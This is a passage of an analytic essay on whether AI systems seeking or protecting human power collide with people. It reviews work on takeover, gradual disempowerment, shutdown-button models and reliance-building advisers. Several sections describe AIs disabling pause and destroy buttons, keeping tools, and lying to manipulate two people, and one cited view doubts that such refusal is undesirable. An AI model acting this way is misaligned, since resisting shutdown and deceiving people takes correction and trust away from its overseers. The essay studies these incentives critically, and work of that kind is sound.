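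The trade-off can also change over time. Abel and colleagues say that an agent may alternate between phases of high plasticity and high empowerment. For example, an AI could take instructions in the morning and carry them out in the afternoon. The theorem allows this because it limits the two quantities only when they are measured over the same period.

Most of an AI's environment isn't human. Abel and colleagues describe a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a light and a lever. At one end the lever does nothing, so the mouse can learn from the changing light but can't control it. The lever's effect is complete at the other end, where the mouse controls the light fully but learns nothing new from it. If an AI gained control over a light, a factory or a mine, the theorem would limit what it could learn from the same signals, but wouldn't show that any human had lost influence.

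The influence that people and an AI have on each other also differs from their influence on the world. A person's one-bit "yes" can lead an AI to build them a house. An AI could also drain the lake that a village depends on without exchanging any messages with the villagers. By the theorem's measure, neither would have influenced the other, although the villagers would have lost a great deal of power.

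### Losing power when no AI seeks it

People might also lose power without any AI trying to gain it and without a sudden jump in AI ability. Researchers call this *gradual disempowerment*. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes, spending and cooperation. If AI systems come to supply these more cheaply, that need weakens, and people's loss of influence could become permanent.

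Turner's thesis includes a scenario of this kind. Facebook already uses machine learning to hold its users' attention, and Turner imagines much smaller firms acquiring AI systems that compete just as intensely for customers' attention and money. The world fills with thousands of systems that each have a narrow task and are difficult or impossible to remove. Turner calls the details implausibly specific, but he thinks humanity would effectively have lost control of the future in such a world.

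The losses could be hard to notice as they happen. Suppose a town hands 1,000 decisions to software, one at a time, and each handover removes a thousandth of the influence that residents still have. At the end, residents have about 37% of their original influence. A safety check that measured each handover separately and ignored losses below 1% would approve all of them.

This argument depends on how far institutions serve people because they need them. Voters and property owners also have legal rights, which don't disappear when their work loses its value. But courts and governments have to uphold those rights, and they too may do so partly because they need people.

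Gradual disempowerment worsens the prospects for human power, but it isn't evidence that power is scarce. If the town's procedures became too complicated for anybody to influence, the residents would lose power, possibly without anyone gaining it. An AI that never sought power could still contribute to this. A human-power objective would at least give an AI a reason not to, if it counted the combined effect of many small changes.

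### Why an AI's gain need not be a human loss

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2024) asks whether humans would lose power if AI systems gained substantial power. He assumes that these systems won't care about human flourishing, which excludes an AI with a human-power objective. Even then, he finds that disempowerment doesn't follow automatically.

Bales distinguishes *power-to*, the capacity to do a wide range of things, from *power-over*, the ability to make somebody do what they otherwise wouldn't. Power-over isn't always harmful, since a good basketball coach has it over a team that agrees to be coached. When it is illegitimate, Bales calls it domination, and one party's domination is always another's disempowerment. Power-to, however, can increase for several people at once. A researcher who finds a cure for cancer may become rich and able to do more, and the patients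 may be able to do more too.

The quick argument for collision confuses power-to with power-over. Instrumental convergence gives AI systems a reason to gain power-to, but only power-over necessarily comes at someone else's expense. In Stavrianos's theorem, POWER measures power-to, and one player's gain at equilibrium is another's loss only because the game fixes the total reward. The cure for cancer raises the total, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

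Bales then looks for better arguments. An AI might seek power over people to use their labour or to stop them from switching it off, but only if its abilities fell within what he calls a "Goldilocks zone". An AI below the zone couldn't overpower people, while one above it would gain little by controlling them, because it could do the work better itself and would have little to fear from them. AI might pass through the zone as it improves, but Bales also considers it possible that any AI able to control people would already have no need to, in which case the zone wouldn't exist.

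Force would also have to work better than trade. A country can take the products of another's labour by conquest, but war is costly and uncertain, so buying them is often better. People attacked by an AI might try to shut it down, with help from other AI systems they controlled or were allied with. Bales adds that trade can itself be a means of control, so people could lose power even through peaceful dealings.

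The trade argument is weakest in a gradual disempowerment scenario, because an AI has a reason to trade with people only while they have something it wants. Bales cites research which found that trade between two countries makes war between them less likely, but that trade with many partners can make war more likely, because each country then depends less on any one partner. If AI systems could get most of what they needed from one another, trade would protect people less.

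An AI could also disempower people without controlling them, by taking resources they need. This could happen whether or not the AI is in the Goldilocks zone, because it may want the land or the energy even if people are neither useful nor dangerous to it. Bales thinks the outcome depends mainly on how much the AI wants. An AI with a narrowly scoped goal, such as advising on one share purchase within the next minute, needs few resources. An AI with a broadly scoped goal, such as making as much money as possible with no limit on time or method, could always use more. Bales considers it an open empirical question whether AI systems will have broadly scoped goals.

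Even then, people might keep some kinds of power while losing others. Bales uses *incapacitation* for losing the capacity to build a flourishing life, and *disenfranchisement* for humanity's loss of influence over the direction of civilization. He imagines that people keep most of the Earth's resources while AI systems take over the rest of the galaxy. People could still live well, but they would have no say in most of what happened. A measure based only on whether each person could reach their everyday goals would show little or no loss.

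Bales concludes that the case for expecting radical disempowerment is relatively strong if AI systems become far more capable than people, have broadly scoped goals and pursue power without limit. He considers the existing arguments for these assumptions speculative, so he leaves the matter unsettled. He finds narrower goals less worrying, but acknowledges that many systems with modest goals could together take what people need, as locusts can strip a field though each eats very little. He sets that possibility aside because it would need a paper of its own.

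## Whether the collision remains when the AI's goal is human power

Bales's arguments don't cover an AI whose goal is human power. Such an AI scores better when people can do more, but it shares limited land, energy and hardware with everyone else, so it isn't obvious that the collision goes away.

"Power is scarce" can mean three things. It can mean that resources are *rival*, so a person can't use a machine while the AI is using it. It can mean that the two parties' powers add up to a constant, so any gain for one is an equal loss for the other. Or it can mean that their objectives conflict, so the AI does better at its task when people do worse at theirs. Arguments for a collision often move from rival resources to conflicting objectives as though they were the same thing. An invented example with four tools shows that they are different.

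### Four tools

A human and an AI divide four tools between them. Each party can bring about one outcome without tools, and one more for each tool it holds. The outcomes last and rewards are uniformly distributed, so a party with k outcomes has a POWER of k/(k + 1). If the human holds h tools, the human's POWER is (1 + h)/(2 + h) and the AI's is (5 − h)/(6 − h).

| Tools the human holds | Human's POWER | AI's POWER | Sum |
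|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 1.47 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 1.47 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 1.33 |

Neither party can use a tool that the other holds, but the two parties' POWERs don't add up to a constant. Each extra option adds less POWER than the one before, so moving a tool from the party with many to the party with few raises the total. An AI that holds all four tools loses 0.03 by handing one over, while the human gains 0.17.

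Whether powers add up to a constant also depends on how one measures them. If power were a party's share of the tools, the total would be 1 for every division. In bits of empowerment, the total would range from 2.3 to 3.2, although the tools are equally rival under all three measures.

Whether the AI and the human are in conflict depends on the AI's objective. An AI that maximizes its own POWER keeps all four tools, and one that maximizes the sum of its own and the human's POWER splits them evenly. An AI that maximizes the human's POWER gives the human all four. This lowers its own POWER from 0.83 to 0.50, but its objective doesn't depend on its own POWER. It would give away all the tools even if power meant a share of them, where every gain for the human is an equal loss for the AI. Stavrianos's theorem about constant-sum games doesn't apply to this AI, because its reward rises with the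 human's power.

Objectives can also conflict when neither side uses up anything the other needs. Two people who share a room may want it at different temperatures. Neither uses up the warmth, but the room can have only one temperature at a time, so they can't both get what they want.

Many designers will want an AI that also has a job of its own, for which it may need tools. Suppose its score is a weighted sum of the human's POWER and its own. Handing over the last tool adds 1/30 to the human's POWER and takes 1/6 from the AI's, so the AI gives it up only if the human's POWER has more than five times the weight of its own. With equal weights, it keeps two tools. The degree of conflict therefore depends on the weights, and a moderate weight on the AI's own power brings some of it back. Heitzig and Potham avoid this by giving their robot no outside task and no reward for its own power.

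The example assumes that every tool helps the human more when the human holds it than when the AI does, which isn't true of all tools. It also assumes that the two parties affect each other only through who holds the tools, but in most real situations, what one party does with its options changes what the other's options are worth.

### A human and an AI on a grid

In the online post series *Instrumental convergence*, Harris and simonsdsuo (2022) simulated such situations using Harris's definition of POWER for a human and a dominant AI. Their smallest world is a 3×3 grid. The human and the AI each occupy one cell, possibly the same one, so there are 81 joint states. They act at the same time, and each moves to a neighbouring cell or stays put. A reward function gives every joint state a random number between 0 and 1.

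In the simulation, the human learns first while the AI moves at random, which represents a time before the AI is built. For each of many reward functions, the simulation finds the human's best policy and freezes it, then finds the AI's best policy against it, using a reward function for the AI. This order reflects an assumption that a powerful AI learns so much faster than people that they seem to stand still by comparison.

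The human's POWER in joint state s is then

POWER_H(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V_H(s) − R_H(s)]

V_H(s) is the discounted reward the human collects from s by following the old policy, now that the AI has optimized against it. R_H(s) is the human's reward for the present state, and E averages over pairs of reward functions. The formula in the main text of the posts subtracts the AI's reward instead of R_H(s), evidently by mistake, but the average is the same because both rewards average ½. The AI's POWER has the same form, except that the AI's policy is the best one available, while a human who knew about the AI might do better than the old policy.

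Harris and simonsdsuo computed the correlation between the human's POWER and the AI's across all the joint states to see whether the same situations benefit both. A correlation of 1 means that the human and the AI have more power in exactly the same situations. A negative correlation means that one tends to have less power in situations where the other has more.

If the AI always has the human's reward function, the correlation between its POWER and the human's is 1, because the two receive the same reward at every step and so must have the same POWER. More surprisingly, the human is slightly better off when the AI has more freedom of movement than the human does. The centre cell gives the most freedom and a corner the least. The human's POWER is 0.914 with the human in the centre and the AI in a corner, but 0.921 when they swap places. This is because the AI learned its policy with full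 knowledge of the human's, while the human learned with an AI that moved at random.

If the two reward functions are independent, the correlation is about −0.5. The human now has the most POWER when it is in the centre and the AI is stuck in a corner. The AI also has more POWER in the centre, but the human's position hardly affects the AI's POWER, apparently because the AI can exploit the human's fixed policy almost perfectly from anywhere. Harris and simonsdsuo call this pattern *instrumental misalignment by default*. The human and the AI each tend to have more power in situations where the other has less, even though nobody gave the AI a goal opposed to the human's.

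They also tried cases in between, where the AI has the human's exact reward function with some probability and an unrelated one otherwise. The correlation between the two POWERs rises steadily as that probability increases, and reaches zero when the rewards have a correlation of about 0.2. So in this world, an AI and a human with unrelated goals have opposed interests in power, and their goals have to agree somewhat before that opposition disappears.

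### Why independent goals collide here

In this grid, the human and the AI can stand on the same cell and walk through each other, so the −0.5 can't be the result of competition for space.

The opposition arises because each reward is attached to a pair of positions, the AI's and the human's. Whenever the AI moves, the human faces a new set of rewards for all the cells within reach. The human's goal is statistically independent of the AI's, but the human still has a stake in where the AI stands, much like the two people who share a thermostat. A mobile AI keeps steering towards pairs of positions that suit it, and these are no better than random for the human.

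If each party's reward depended only on its own cell, the AI's position would make no difference to the human, and the correlation between their POWERs would be zero. The result therefore supports the claim that independent goals lead to opposed interests in power if both parties care about the same features of the world. That condition probably holds for much of what people care about, such as the climate, public institutions and the use of land near their homes. It doesn't hold for everything, and the simulation can't show how often it does.

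### What happens when space is rival

The last post uses a larger world, a maze of 31 cells with corridors, junctions and dead ends. In all its experiments, the two agents have independent goals. Each agent can be in any of the 31 cells, so there are 961 joint states. Harris and simonsdsuo then added a rule that the two can't occupy the same cell, which leaves 930 states and makes the cells a rival resource. They ran both versions with short-sighted agents (a discount rate γ of 0.1) and far-sighted ones (γ = 0.99). The correlations between the two agents' POWER were as follows.

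| | Cells can be shared | Cells are rival |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted agents | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted agents | −0.32 | −0.45 |

Among short-sighted agents, making the cells rival reduced the opposition. In one pair of situations, the human stands in the same place while the AI is either beside it in a corridor or further away at a junction. Without rival cells, the human's POWER is higher when the AI is in the corridor (0.680 against 0.653), because the AI has fewer moves there. With rival cells, the neighbouring AI blocks one of the human's moves, and the order reverses (0.640 against 0.651). The AI also loses from being adjacent, so both parties now have a reason to keep their distance, and this shared interest offsets part of the conflict.

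Among far-sighted agents, the same rule made things worse. The maze has a dead-end corridor in its upper right, and an AI at its mouth can stop the human from getting out. The AI's POWER was highest when the human was in that corridor and the AI was close enough to block the exit. The human's POWER was especially low in those positions. Presumably the AI benefits because rewards depend on both positions, so trapping the human gives it more control over its own reward. This advantage appeared quite suddenly as γ rose above about 0.9, which surprised the experimenters. At lower values of γ, the AI gained nothing visible from the blocking position.

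So rivalry alone doesn't determine how far two parties' interests in power diverge. The same rule about sharing cells raised the correlation in one case and lowered it in the other. The table also shows that the patient pair was less opposed than the impatient pair when agents could share cells, and equally opposed when they couldn't. This gives only limited support to the idea that far-sighted agents must compete more. A single-agent version of the maze suggests that two patient agents would fight over a few central cells, because patience concentrates POWER there.

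### How far the numbers can be trusted

The threshold of 0.2 is the easiest of these findings to misuse. A reward correlation of 0.2 describes a human who has a 20% chance of getting an AI with exactly their goals and an 80% chance of getting one with unrelated goals. No AI in the simulation is one-fifth aligned, so the threshold doesn't show that an AI needs to agree with people only one fifth of the way. POWER in the mixed case is the weighted average of the POWERs in the two pure cases, and a human who gets an AI with unrelated goals is in the same position that produced the −0.5. If Harris and simonsdsuo had instead made the AI's reward in each state a blend of the human's reward and something else, the threshold might have been quite different.

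Correlation is also a poor measure of alignment, as the posts acknowledge. For example, a human might rate 100 states from 0 (worst) to 99 (best), and an AI might give them all the same values except the human's worst state, which it rates 100. The correlation between the two sets of values is high, at 0.94, but an AI that can reach any state will choose the one the human likes least, because maximizing depends only on which state has the highest value.

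The correlation between POWERs has a similar weakness. It weights all joint states equally, although the two parties may spend nearly all their time in a few of them. It also compares states only with one another, so a correlation of −0.5 is compatible with the human having more power in all 81 states than if the AI had never existed, or less in all of them.

The simulated human also can't adapt, because its policy dates from before the AI. A person who had once been stuck in the maze's dead-end corridor would probably stop going in there. Stavrianos's definition instead assumes that a player can switch to the best response while everyone else keeps the same strategy. It gives the person in matching pennies who plays heads 80% of the time a POWER of 1, but with their habits frozen, as in the grid, it would be only 0.2. The grid results therefore probably exaggerate how badly people would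 do against an AI that improved slowly enough for them to respond.

The assumption that the AI has perfect knowledge errs in the other direction. The AI knows the human's policy exactly, so when their goals are identical there is no room for misunderstanding. One reader of the posts imagined two agents that want to build the same house but can't see each other's reasoning. Each might worry that the house could come out wrong without it, and so start to protect itself and collect resources, until the two were fighting despite having the same goal. Harris agreed that the model offers little insight into this situation. The gap is important because self-protection is one of the behaviours people fear most in capable AI.

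Harris and simonsdsuo ran hundreds of experiments but describe only a handful. They call their conclusions anecdotal, though they think their finding of misalignment by default is fairly robust. They also note that their rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, while real rewards tend to be rare and very unequal. In early tests, for which they show no data, a human who had trained alongside a predictable AI coped less well with the optimized AI than a human who had trained alongside a random one.

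### From shared goals to a human-power objective

None of these AIs has the human's power as its goal. The closest is the AI whose goals are identical to the human's, but sharing a person's goals is different from protecting that person's power. If this AI would use the four tools exactly as the human would have, it wouldn't matter to the human which of them held the tools, so the AI could keep them all.

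That arrangement is fragile, however, because sharing a goal with the AI removes the conflict but leaves the human dependent on it. Li and Dennis warn in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* that training cooperative agents purely on task reward can concentrate power so much that one agent's failure or hostility ruins the outcome for all of them. They propose limiting that concentration explicitly. In the four-tool example, suppose the AI uses whatever tools it holds for the human, so that the human effectively has five outcomes and a POWER of 0.83 however they divide the tools. If the AI then breaks down, the human's POWER falls to 0.50 with no tools and 0.75 with two, but stays at 0.83 with all four.

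An AI with a human-power objective would hand over the tools, at least when the human can use them. A grid simulation by Heitzig and Potham gives a small demonstration with rival space. A locked door kept a human from part of the world, and the robot's objective was the human's power. In all five training runs, the robot fetched a key, unlocked the door and then stepped out of the human's way. The cell it left was rival, like the corridor in the maze, where an AI with an unrelated goal gained power from being able to stand in the way. But the robot had no other use for the cell, so leaving it did not set back its objective. The demonstration confirms the logic of the four tools in a world where the objective was simple to write down.

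### Who gets the tools

With more than one person, rivalry returns, this time between the people. An AI that gives away all four tools still has to decide who receives them, and a tool given to one person can't go to another.

Heitzig and Potham's formula for adding up power usually favours an even division. With their inequality parameter ξ set to 1, the AI tries to minimize the sum of 1/k over all people, where k is the number of outcomes a person can reliably bring about. Suppose two people each start with one outcome, and each tool they receive adds one more. Giving them two tools each makes the sum ⅓ + ⅓ = 0.67. Giving three tools to one and one to the other makes it 0.75, and giving all four to the same person makes it 1.2.

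The answer changes if the tools are worth much more together than apart. Suppose they are four parts of a boat, which opens four new outcomes when complete and none before then. An even split leaves both people where they started, with a sum of 2. Giving one person the whole boat brings the sum down to 1.2, so the AI does that. Two people who could take turns with the boat might both do well, but only if the AI's model of the world includes sharing. Heitzig and Potham leave the question of how people's choices affect one another's power to future research, so it isn't clear what their AI would do if the person with the boat charged the other for every crossing.

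For the person without the boat, a powerful AI has still put something they want out of reach. The AI isn't competing with them, and it may have divided things as fairly as the circumstances allow, but a person can lose power when someone else gains it just as surely as when the AI does.

### When the measure is wrong

This becomes more serious if the AI's list of people is incomplete. Heitzig and Potham expect difficulty in deciding who counts as human in very large settings. Suppose a neighbour whom the AI doesn't count has four tools, and a person it does count has none. If the AI moves all four tools to the counted person, that person's POWER rises from 0.50 to 0.83 and the neighbour's falls from 0.83 to 0.50. The AI counts only the gain, so it treats the neighbour the same way as an AI that wants the tools for itself.

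Leaving some of a person's possible goals out of the AI's measure has a similar effect. Suppose three of the tools open one outcome each, as before, and the fourth opens three outcomes that the measure omits. The AI could also keep the fourth tool and use it to open one outcome that the measure includes. If it hands the tool over, the human has seven outcomes and a POWER of 0.875, but the AI counts only four and calculates 0.80. If it keeps the tool, the human has five outcomes, all of them counted, and a POWER of 0.83. The AI therefore keeps the tool, which lowers the human's real power but raises the figure the AI calculates. If the human asks for the tool, the AI has a reason to refuse, even though it has no interest in power for itself.

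The loss in that example is small, but a small error in the measure doesn't guarantee a small loss. An AI's estimate of human power could be correct in 99 of 100 states and still rank the worst state highest, as in the example with a correlation of 0.94. Soft maximization offers only limited protection against such errors.

Many of these errors become conflicts because the resources involved are rival, meaning that one party's use of them prevents another's. If the AI could copy the fourth tool, it would have no reason to refuse to give the human one, since it could use its own copy to open the outcome it counts. Information can often be copied, so an AI with a slightly wrong measure of human power might still share what it knows. Land, electricity and machines can't be shared this way, so an AI that misjudges their value to people will withhold some of them or give them to the wrong person.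 A correct human-power objective removes the AI's reason to compete with people for these resources, but they remain limited, so people's hold on them depends on the AI having the right measure.

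## Whether an AI that protects human power gathers power of its own

An AI with a correct human-power objective has no reason to compete with people for resources, but it still has to keep running and hold some resources to be of much help. In 2025, Heitzig and Potham predicted that their AI would protect its own existence and functioning and that, "by definition", it would not disempower humans.

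Whether both predictions can hold depends on how much power people would have without the AI. Heitzig and Potham examine this using a model of a robot with two buttons.

### The pause button and the destroy button

In the model, one person can attain y goals while the robot is running and a smaller number, x, while it isn't. A pause button stops the robot until the person presses it again, and a destroy button stops it for good. The robot decides which buttons work. A working button gives the person a little extra power, because pausing or destroying the robot is itself a goal they might have. The pause button alone adds one attainable goal, and both buttons together add two.

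If the pause button works, the robot expects to spend a share p of its time paused. If the destroy button works, the robot expects the person to press that button with probability q at each step. It then picks the setting that gives the person the most long-term power: no working buttons, only the pause button, or both.

Heitzig and Potham state in Proposition 10 of their 2026 paper that the robot disables the destroy button for most values, but leaves the pause button working unless p, q or the gap between y and x is too large. They explain that a paused robot can come back and help, whereas destroying it makes the person's loss permanent. In their example, y is 100, x is 90 and the robot's discount rate γ is 0.99. The robot then leaves only the pause button working as long as p is below about 1/11 and q isn't negligible.

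The 1/11 comes from a simple comparison. With the parameters for inequality and for variation over time both set to 1, the robot tries to keep the discounted sum of 1/(number of attainable goals) low. With no buttons, each step adds 1/y. With a pause button, a step adds 1/(y + 1) while the robot runs and 1/(x + 1) while it is paused. The pause button is worth having if

γp < (x + 1) / (y(y − x))

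which is 91/1,000 in the example. The 2026 text describes x and y as bits, but the proof treats them as numbers of goals, as the 2025 paper did. If they really were bits, the robot would accept being paused only about 0.1% of the time, because a gap of 10 bits is a factor of about 1,000 in goals.

The same formulas show how the robot's tolerance changes with its usefulness. The table keeps y at 100 and γ at 0.99, and its last column assumes the person never pauses the robot.

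| Goals the person can attain without the robot | The pause button works if the robot expects to be paused | The destroy button works if the robot expects the person to press it |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | less than 9% of the time | less than once in 1,200 steps |
| 50 | less than 1% of the time | less than once in 10,000 steps |
| 10 | less than 0.1% of the time | less than once in 92,000 steps |

So the more a person depends on the robot, the less the robot lets them turn it off. The 2025 paper made this problem look rare. Heitzig and Potham reported that, for a person with a 1% chance of pressing each button, the robot would disable both only if the person could attain about one goal out of 100 without it. The formulas in the 2026 appendix give a cut-off of about 49 goals, so the robot would disable both for anybody who relied on it for more than about half of what they could do.

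The proof also assumes a robot that always takes the best-scoring option, though Heitzig and Potham recommend soft maximization. The difference matters a lot here because the scores are so close. With x at 90, p and q both at 1%, and the softness setting from their 2025 simulation (β = 5), a robot making one permanent choice would enable only the pause button 37% of the time, disable both buttons 35% of the time, and enable both 28% of the time. The proposition is therefore a better guide to the incentive than to what the recommended AI would do.

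### Who has the final say

The obvious objection is that a person whose AI decides which buttons work doesn't have the final say over that AI. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their AI may refuse to be destroyed or even paused. They doubt that this is clearly undesirable, since the AI would refuse only when refusing increases human power as their formula measures it.

That defence is weakest when the AI is wrong about its own usefulness. Suppose the robot believes it raises a person's attainable goals from 90 to 100, but it actually lowers them to 60. Destroying it would give the person back 30 goals, yet the robot disables the button because of its mistaken belief. The person could instead try to keep it paused forever, but a robot that expected this would set p close to 1 and disable the pause button too.

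The buttons also have very little value in the model. Being able to pause the robot counts as one of about 100 goals, the same as being able to have a different breakfast. Real people want an off switch mainly because it protects their other goals if the AI malfunctions, but the robot in the model never malfunctions. The buttons would have more value in a model where it could, and one of the remedies below relies on this.

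### Power the AI gains along the way

Even an AI that doesn't resist shutdown can end up with more power than the people it serves. Heitzig and Potham call this inadvertent power seeking. For example, an AI that does research for someone and reports everything it finds may still be the only one able to understand some of the results.

In a more detailed example from their 2025 supplement, a robot faces a row of boxes full of switches, each of which controls a different aspect of the world. Fewer than half the switches in each box have labels a human can read, and only the robot can read the rest. The robot can open boxes and hand switches over, but it can't explain them. It hands over the readable switches at once and keeps the rest, because handing those over would take time and wouldn't help the person. If each box holds ten switches, four of them readable, then after ten boxes the person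 controls 40 aspects of the world and the robot controls 60.

The robot leaves its 60 switches alone as long as flipping them is useless. But if the next box opens only after it has flipped the unreadable switches from the last one, it flips them all. Flipping some of the switches might also destroy the world. A softly maximizing robot has some chance of flipping one of these by mistake, so if they become more common from box to box, it does best to stop opening boxes at some point. Making the robot softer means it should stop earlier, but also makes it more likely to open another box by mistake. Heitzig and Potham suggest that the robot should plan as if it were more error-prone than it is, and then act less softly than it planned.

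Manipulation gives an AI a different kind of power. In another example from the supplement, two people each decide whether to cooperate or defect. Each has one goal, which they attain with probability 3/4 if both cooperate and 1/6 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector succeeds for certain and the other succeeds with probability 1/3. Each person therefore does best to defect if they expect the other to cooperate, but to cooperate if they expect the other to defect. The AI can get both to cooperate by convincing each that the other is about to defect.

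With the reliability exponent ζ at 2 and the inequality parameter at 1, the two people's aggregate power is −1.8 bits after the lie, compared with −3.3 bits if they correctly expect one to defect and the other to cooperate. Both people do better than they were led to expect, and the supplement suggests that this might justify the deception. But the lie works only while the AI controls what each person believes about the other, so the AI has a reason to keep that control and to discourage them from talking directly.

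Dependence can build up even when an AI has no tools and only gives advice. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models a person who follows an adviser's messages a fraction ε of the time and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. Each message can increase this reliance:

next ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

Here η measures how strongly a message builds reliance, and δ is the rate at which reliance fades. (This η is unrelated to the parameter in the human-power objective.) If η is 0.1 and δ is 0.02, a person who starts out independent follows the advice 60% of the time after ten rounds and approaches 83% in the long run. Oberman gives the example of a person who at first checks an assistant's driving directions, stops checking because they are usually right, and a year later can't find the way alone.

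Oberman defines a person's power as what they can guarantee whatever the adviser says. If a single decision leads to either success or failure, a person who follows advice 60% of the time can guarantee only a 40% chance of success, however good the actual advice is. Goal-attainment power instead depends on what the AI will actually do, so relying more on a reliable and helpful adviser may even raise it.

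Oberman proves that greater reliance never increases what the person can guarantee, as long as the adviser can recommend anything the person could have done alone. The proof assumes that the person's own decisions don't use the content of the advice, so it doesn't cover someone who hears a suggested route, infers that there is traffic ahead and picks a third route.

Whether an adviser builds reliance on purpose depends on its objective and on how far ahead it plans. If it is rewarded for the person's approval in each round, building reliance becomes its best policy once it plans far enough ahead. In Oberman's worked example, the best policy builds reliance in sessions of sixteen rounds but never in sessions of fifteen. A human-power objective doesn't reward approval, so this result doesn't directly apply to it. Still, the example shows that slightly longer sessions in deployment can create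 an incentive that tests of shorter sessions would miss.

Heitzig and Potham respond to the general worry about AI power in a footnote, saying it is debatable whether a power-seeking robot is a problem if its power goes along with greater human power. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks AI power is bad in itself. A hospital is more powerful than its patients, and most patients benefit from that power. As a safety argument it is much less convincing, because it assumes that the AI measures human power correctly and keeps working as designed. If either assumption fails, people lose more when the AI has more power.

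### An AI that keeps the tools

In a hypothetical example of this trade-off, a woman may want any one of four things, and getting them requires tools that only one party can hold at a time, such as the authority to sign contracts. She gets whichever one she chooses with probability 0.6 if she holds the tools herself, and with probability 0.95 if the AI holds them and acts on her instructions.

With ζ = 2, and ignoring discounting and the goal of staying put, her power is log₂(4 × 0.6²) = 0.53 bits when she holds the tools and log₂(4 × 0.95²) = 1.85 bits when the AI does. The AI therefore keeps the tools. In the four-tool example, an AI with the same kind of objective gave everything away, but here the AI uses the tools more skilfully than she does.

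Now suppose the AI fails entirely with probability d, and the tools are lost when it does. Her chance of success through the AI falls to 0.95(1 − d). Handing the tools over is better only if this is less than 0.6, so d must be above about 0.37, and an AI that believed it had a one-in-three chance of failing completely would still keep the tools.

The cut-off is lower if the AI treats its failure as a situation she has to live in, because its risk aversion then applies. The calculation must then include the goal of staying put, because otherwise her power after a failure would be the logarithm of zero. With that goal included, the sum inside the logarithm is 4.61 while the AI works, 1 after it fails, and 2.44 if she has the tools. An AI that minimizes the average of 1 divided by this sum hands over the tools when d exceeds about 0.25, which is still far more than anyone would accept from a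 system that managed their affairs.

### Planning for failure

Heitzig and Potham propose making the AI plan as if it might stop working, whether or not this is likely. Their appendix requires the assumed chance of failure at each step to exceed 1 − γ, which is 1% when γ is 0.99. At that rate, if failures are permanent, the AI plans as if it will be out of action for about half of its discounted future. That share exceeds both cut-offs, so the AI gives the woman her tools.

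This leaves her worse off if the AI is in fact reliable. If its true chance of failure is 1%, she would succeed about 94% of the time through the AI and only 60% of the time using the tools herself. She loses much less under an intermediate arrangement. Suppose she can take the tools back if the AI fails, but the extra safeguards reduce its success rate from 95% to 90%. If the AI assumes a 10% chance of failure, it puts her chance of success at 87% with the safeguards and 85.5% without them, so it installs them. An AI that assumed no failures would reject them. This seems to me the strongest argument for the remedy, because even a moderate assumed failure rate gives the AI a reason to keep backups and to teach people to manage without it.

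A failed AI does nothing, but a corrupted one might work against people. Heitzig and Potham suggest having the AI plan for this as well, by reversing the sign of human power in states where it is corrupted, and of long-term power whenever it looks ahead from a healthy state to a corrupted one. Taken literally, this rule can score a corrupted future above a healthy one. With γ = 0.99, a person who keeps 10 bits forever has a long-term power of 10 − 6.6 = 3.4, where the 6.6 comes from adding up many steps. In a corrupted future, the two reversals turn the −6.6 into +6.6, so a future in which a corrupted AI leaves the person with 0 bits scores 6.6, higher than the healthy future's 3.4. Designers could avoid this by predicting how a hostile AI would behave and then applying the ordinary formula to the power people would have left.

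Even a corrected version needs a destroy button that the robot cannot disable, which the button model lacks. A hostile robot that decides which buttons work will disable them. A healthy robot that planned for its own corruption would want the destroy button beyond its reach, but it can act on that only if its designers made such a button possible.

### A floor on human power

Designers could instead give the AI some other task and use human power only as a floor. Heitzig and Potham mention two versions, one in which long-term power must not decrease over time and one in which it must not fall below its starting value. The second allows an AI to take back any power it has given. If the woman starts with the tools and 0.53 bits, and the AI raises her to 1.85 bits, it may later return her to 0.53.

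Neither version stops the AI from keeping the tools, since her measured power goes up when the AI takes them. To prevent dependence, the floor would have to apply to what she could do if the AI stopped working. The AI could then hold the tools only if she could take them back and still succeed 60% of the time. This would also remove one reason for the AI to disable the destroy button, because destroying the AI would never leave her below the required level. The AI's other task could still give it a reason to avoid destruction.

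This floor rules out some useful arrangements, including any in which the AI is very reliable but she can't take over. It is also hard to maintain, because people lose skills they don't use. If years of delegation reduced her unaided success rate from 0.6 to 0.5, her unaided power would fall from 0.53 bits to zero, and the AI would have to make her practise even if she didn't want to.

Oberman reaches a similar conclusion about limits on an adviser's influence. A check at deployment isn't enough, because reliance grows afterwards. If a cap holds throughout, a person can lose only a limited part of their guarantee, and resetting the adviser's memory often enough removes its incentive to build reliance. But neither measure restores what the person has already lost by following bad advice.

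### A penalty on the AI's own gains

A more direct remedy is to penalize the AI for acquiring power. Turner developed one such method, *attainable utility preservation*, which rewards an agent for doing its task but penalizes it for changing its ability to do a range of other tasks. For instance, a factory robot that breaks expensive equipment can no longer do many things it could do before, so the penalty discourages the damage even if nobody thought to forbid it. In small simulated worlds, the method produced cautious but effective behaviour even when the other tasks were random. Turner says his thesis doesn't offer a way to reliably prevent AI from seeking power.

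For this purpose, the penalty should apply only to gains, because penalizing losses too would discourage an AI from giving up tools it already has.

Suppose an AI earns a point for each bit of power a person gains and loses λ points for each bit it gains itself. In the example with boxes, a box of ten switches brings the person 4 bits and the robot 6, so a robot that keeps its share opens the box only if λ is below about 0.67. In the delegation example, the person gains 1.33 bits when the AI holds the tools. An AI that gains 2 bits from the tools keeps them only if λ is below about 0.66. A larger penalty prevents the AI from gaining power in both cases, but the person also loses the AI's help.

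The robot with the boxes can avoid the penalty with fewer drawbacks by handing over the unreadable switches as well. This takes time but has no other downside for the person, and the robot had no reason to do it without the penalty. The penalty therefore works best on power that the AI holds but doesn't need, and has the greatest drawbacks when the AI needs its power to be useful.

As Heitzig and Potham point out, Turner's method measures what the agent can do, not what humans can do. It would not register an AI that took away a person's options without gaining any itself. It could also miss influence that builds up through advice. In Oberman's model, a message can increase a person's reliance on the AI while recommending exactly what they would have done anyway, so checking how much each message changes their behaviour detects nothing. A penalty on the AI's future abilities could detect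 this influence, but only if the AI's model of the world includes how people come to rely on the AI.

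## What experiments with empowering assistants have found

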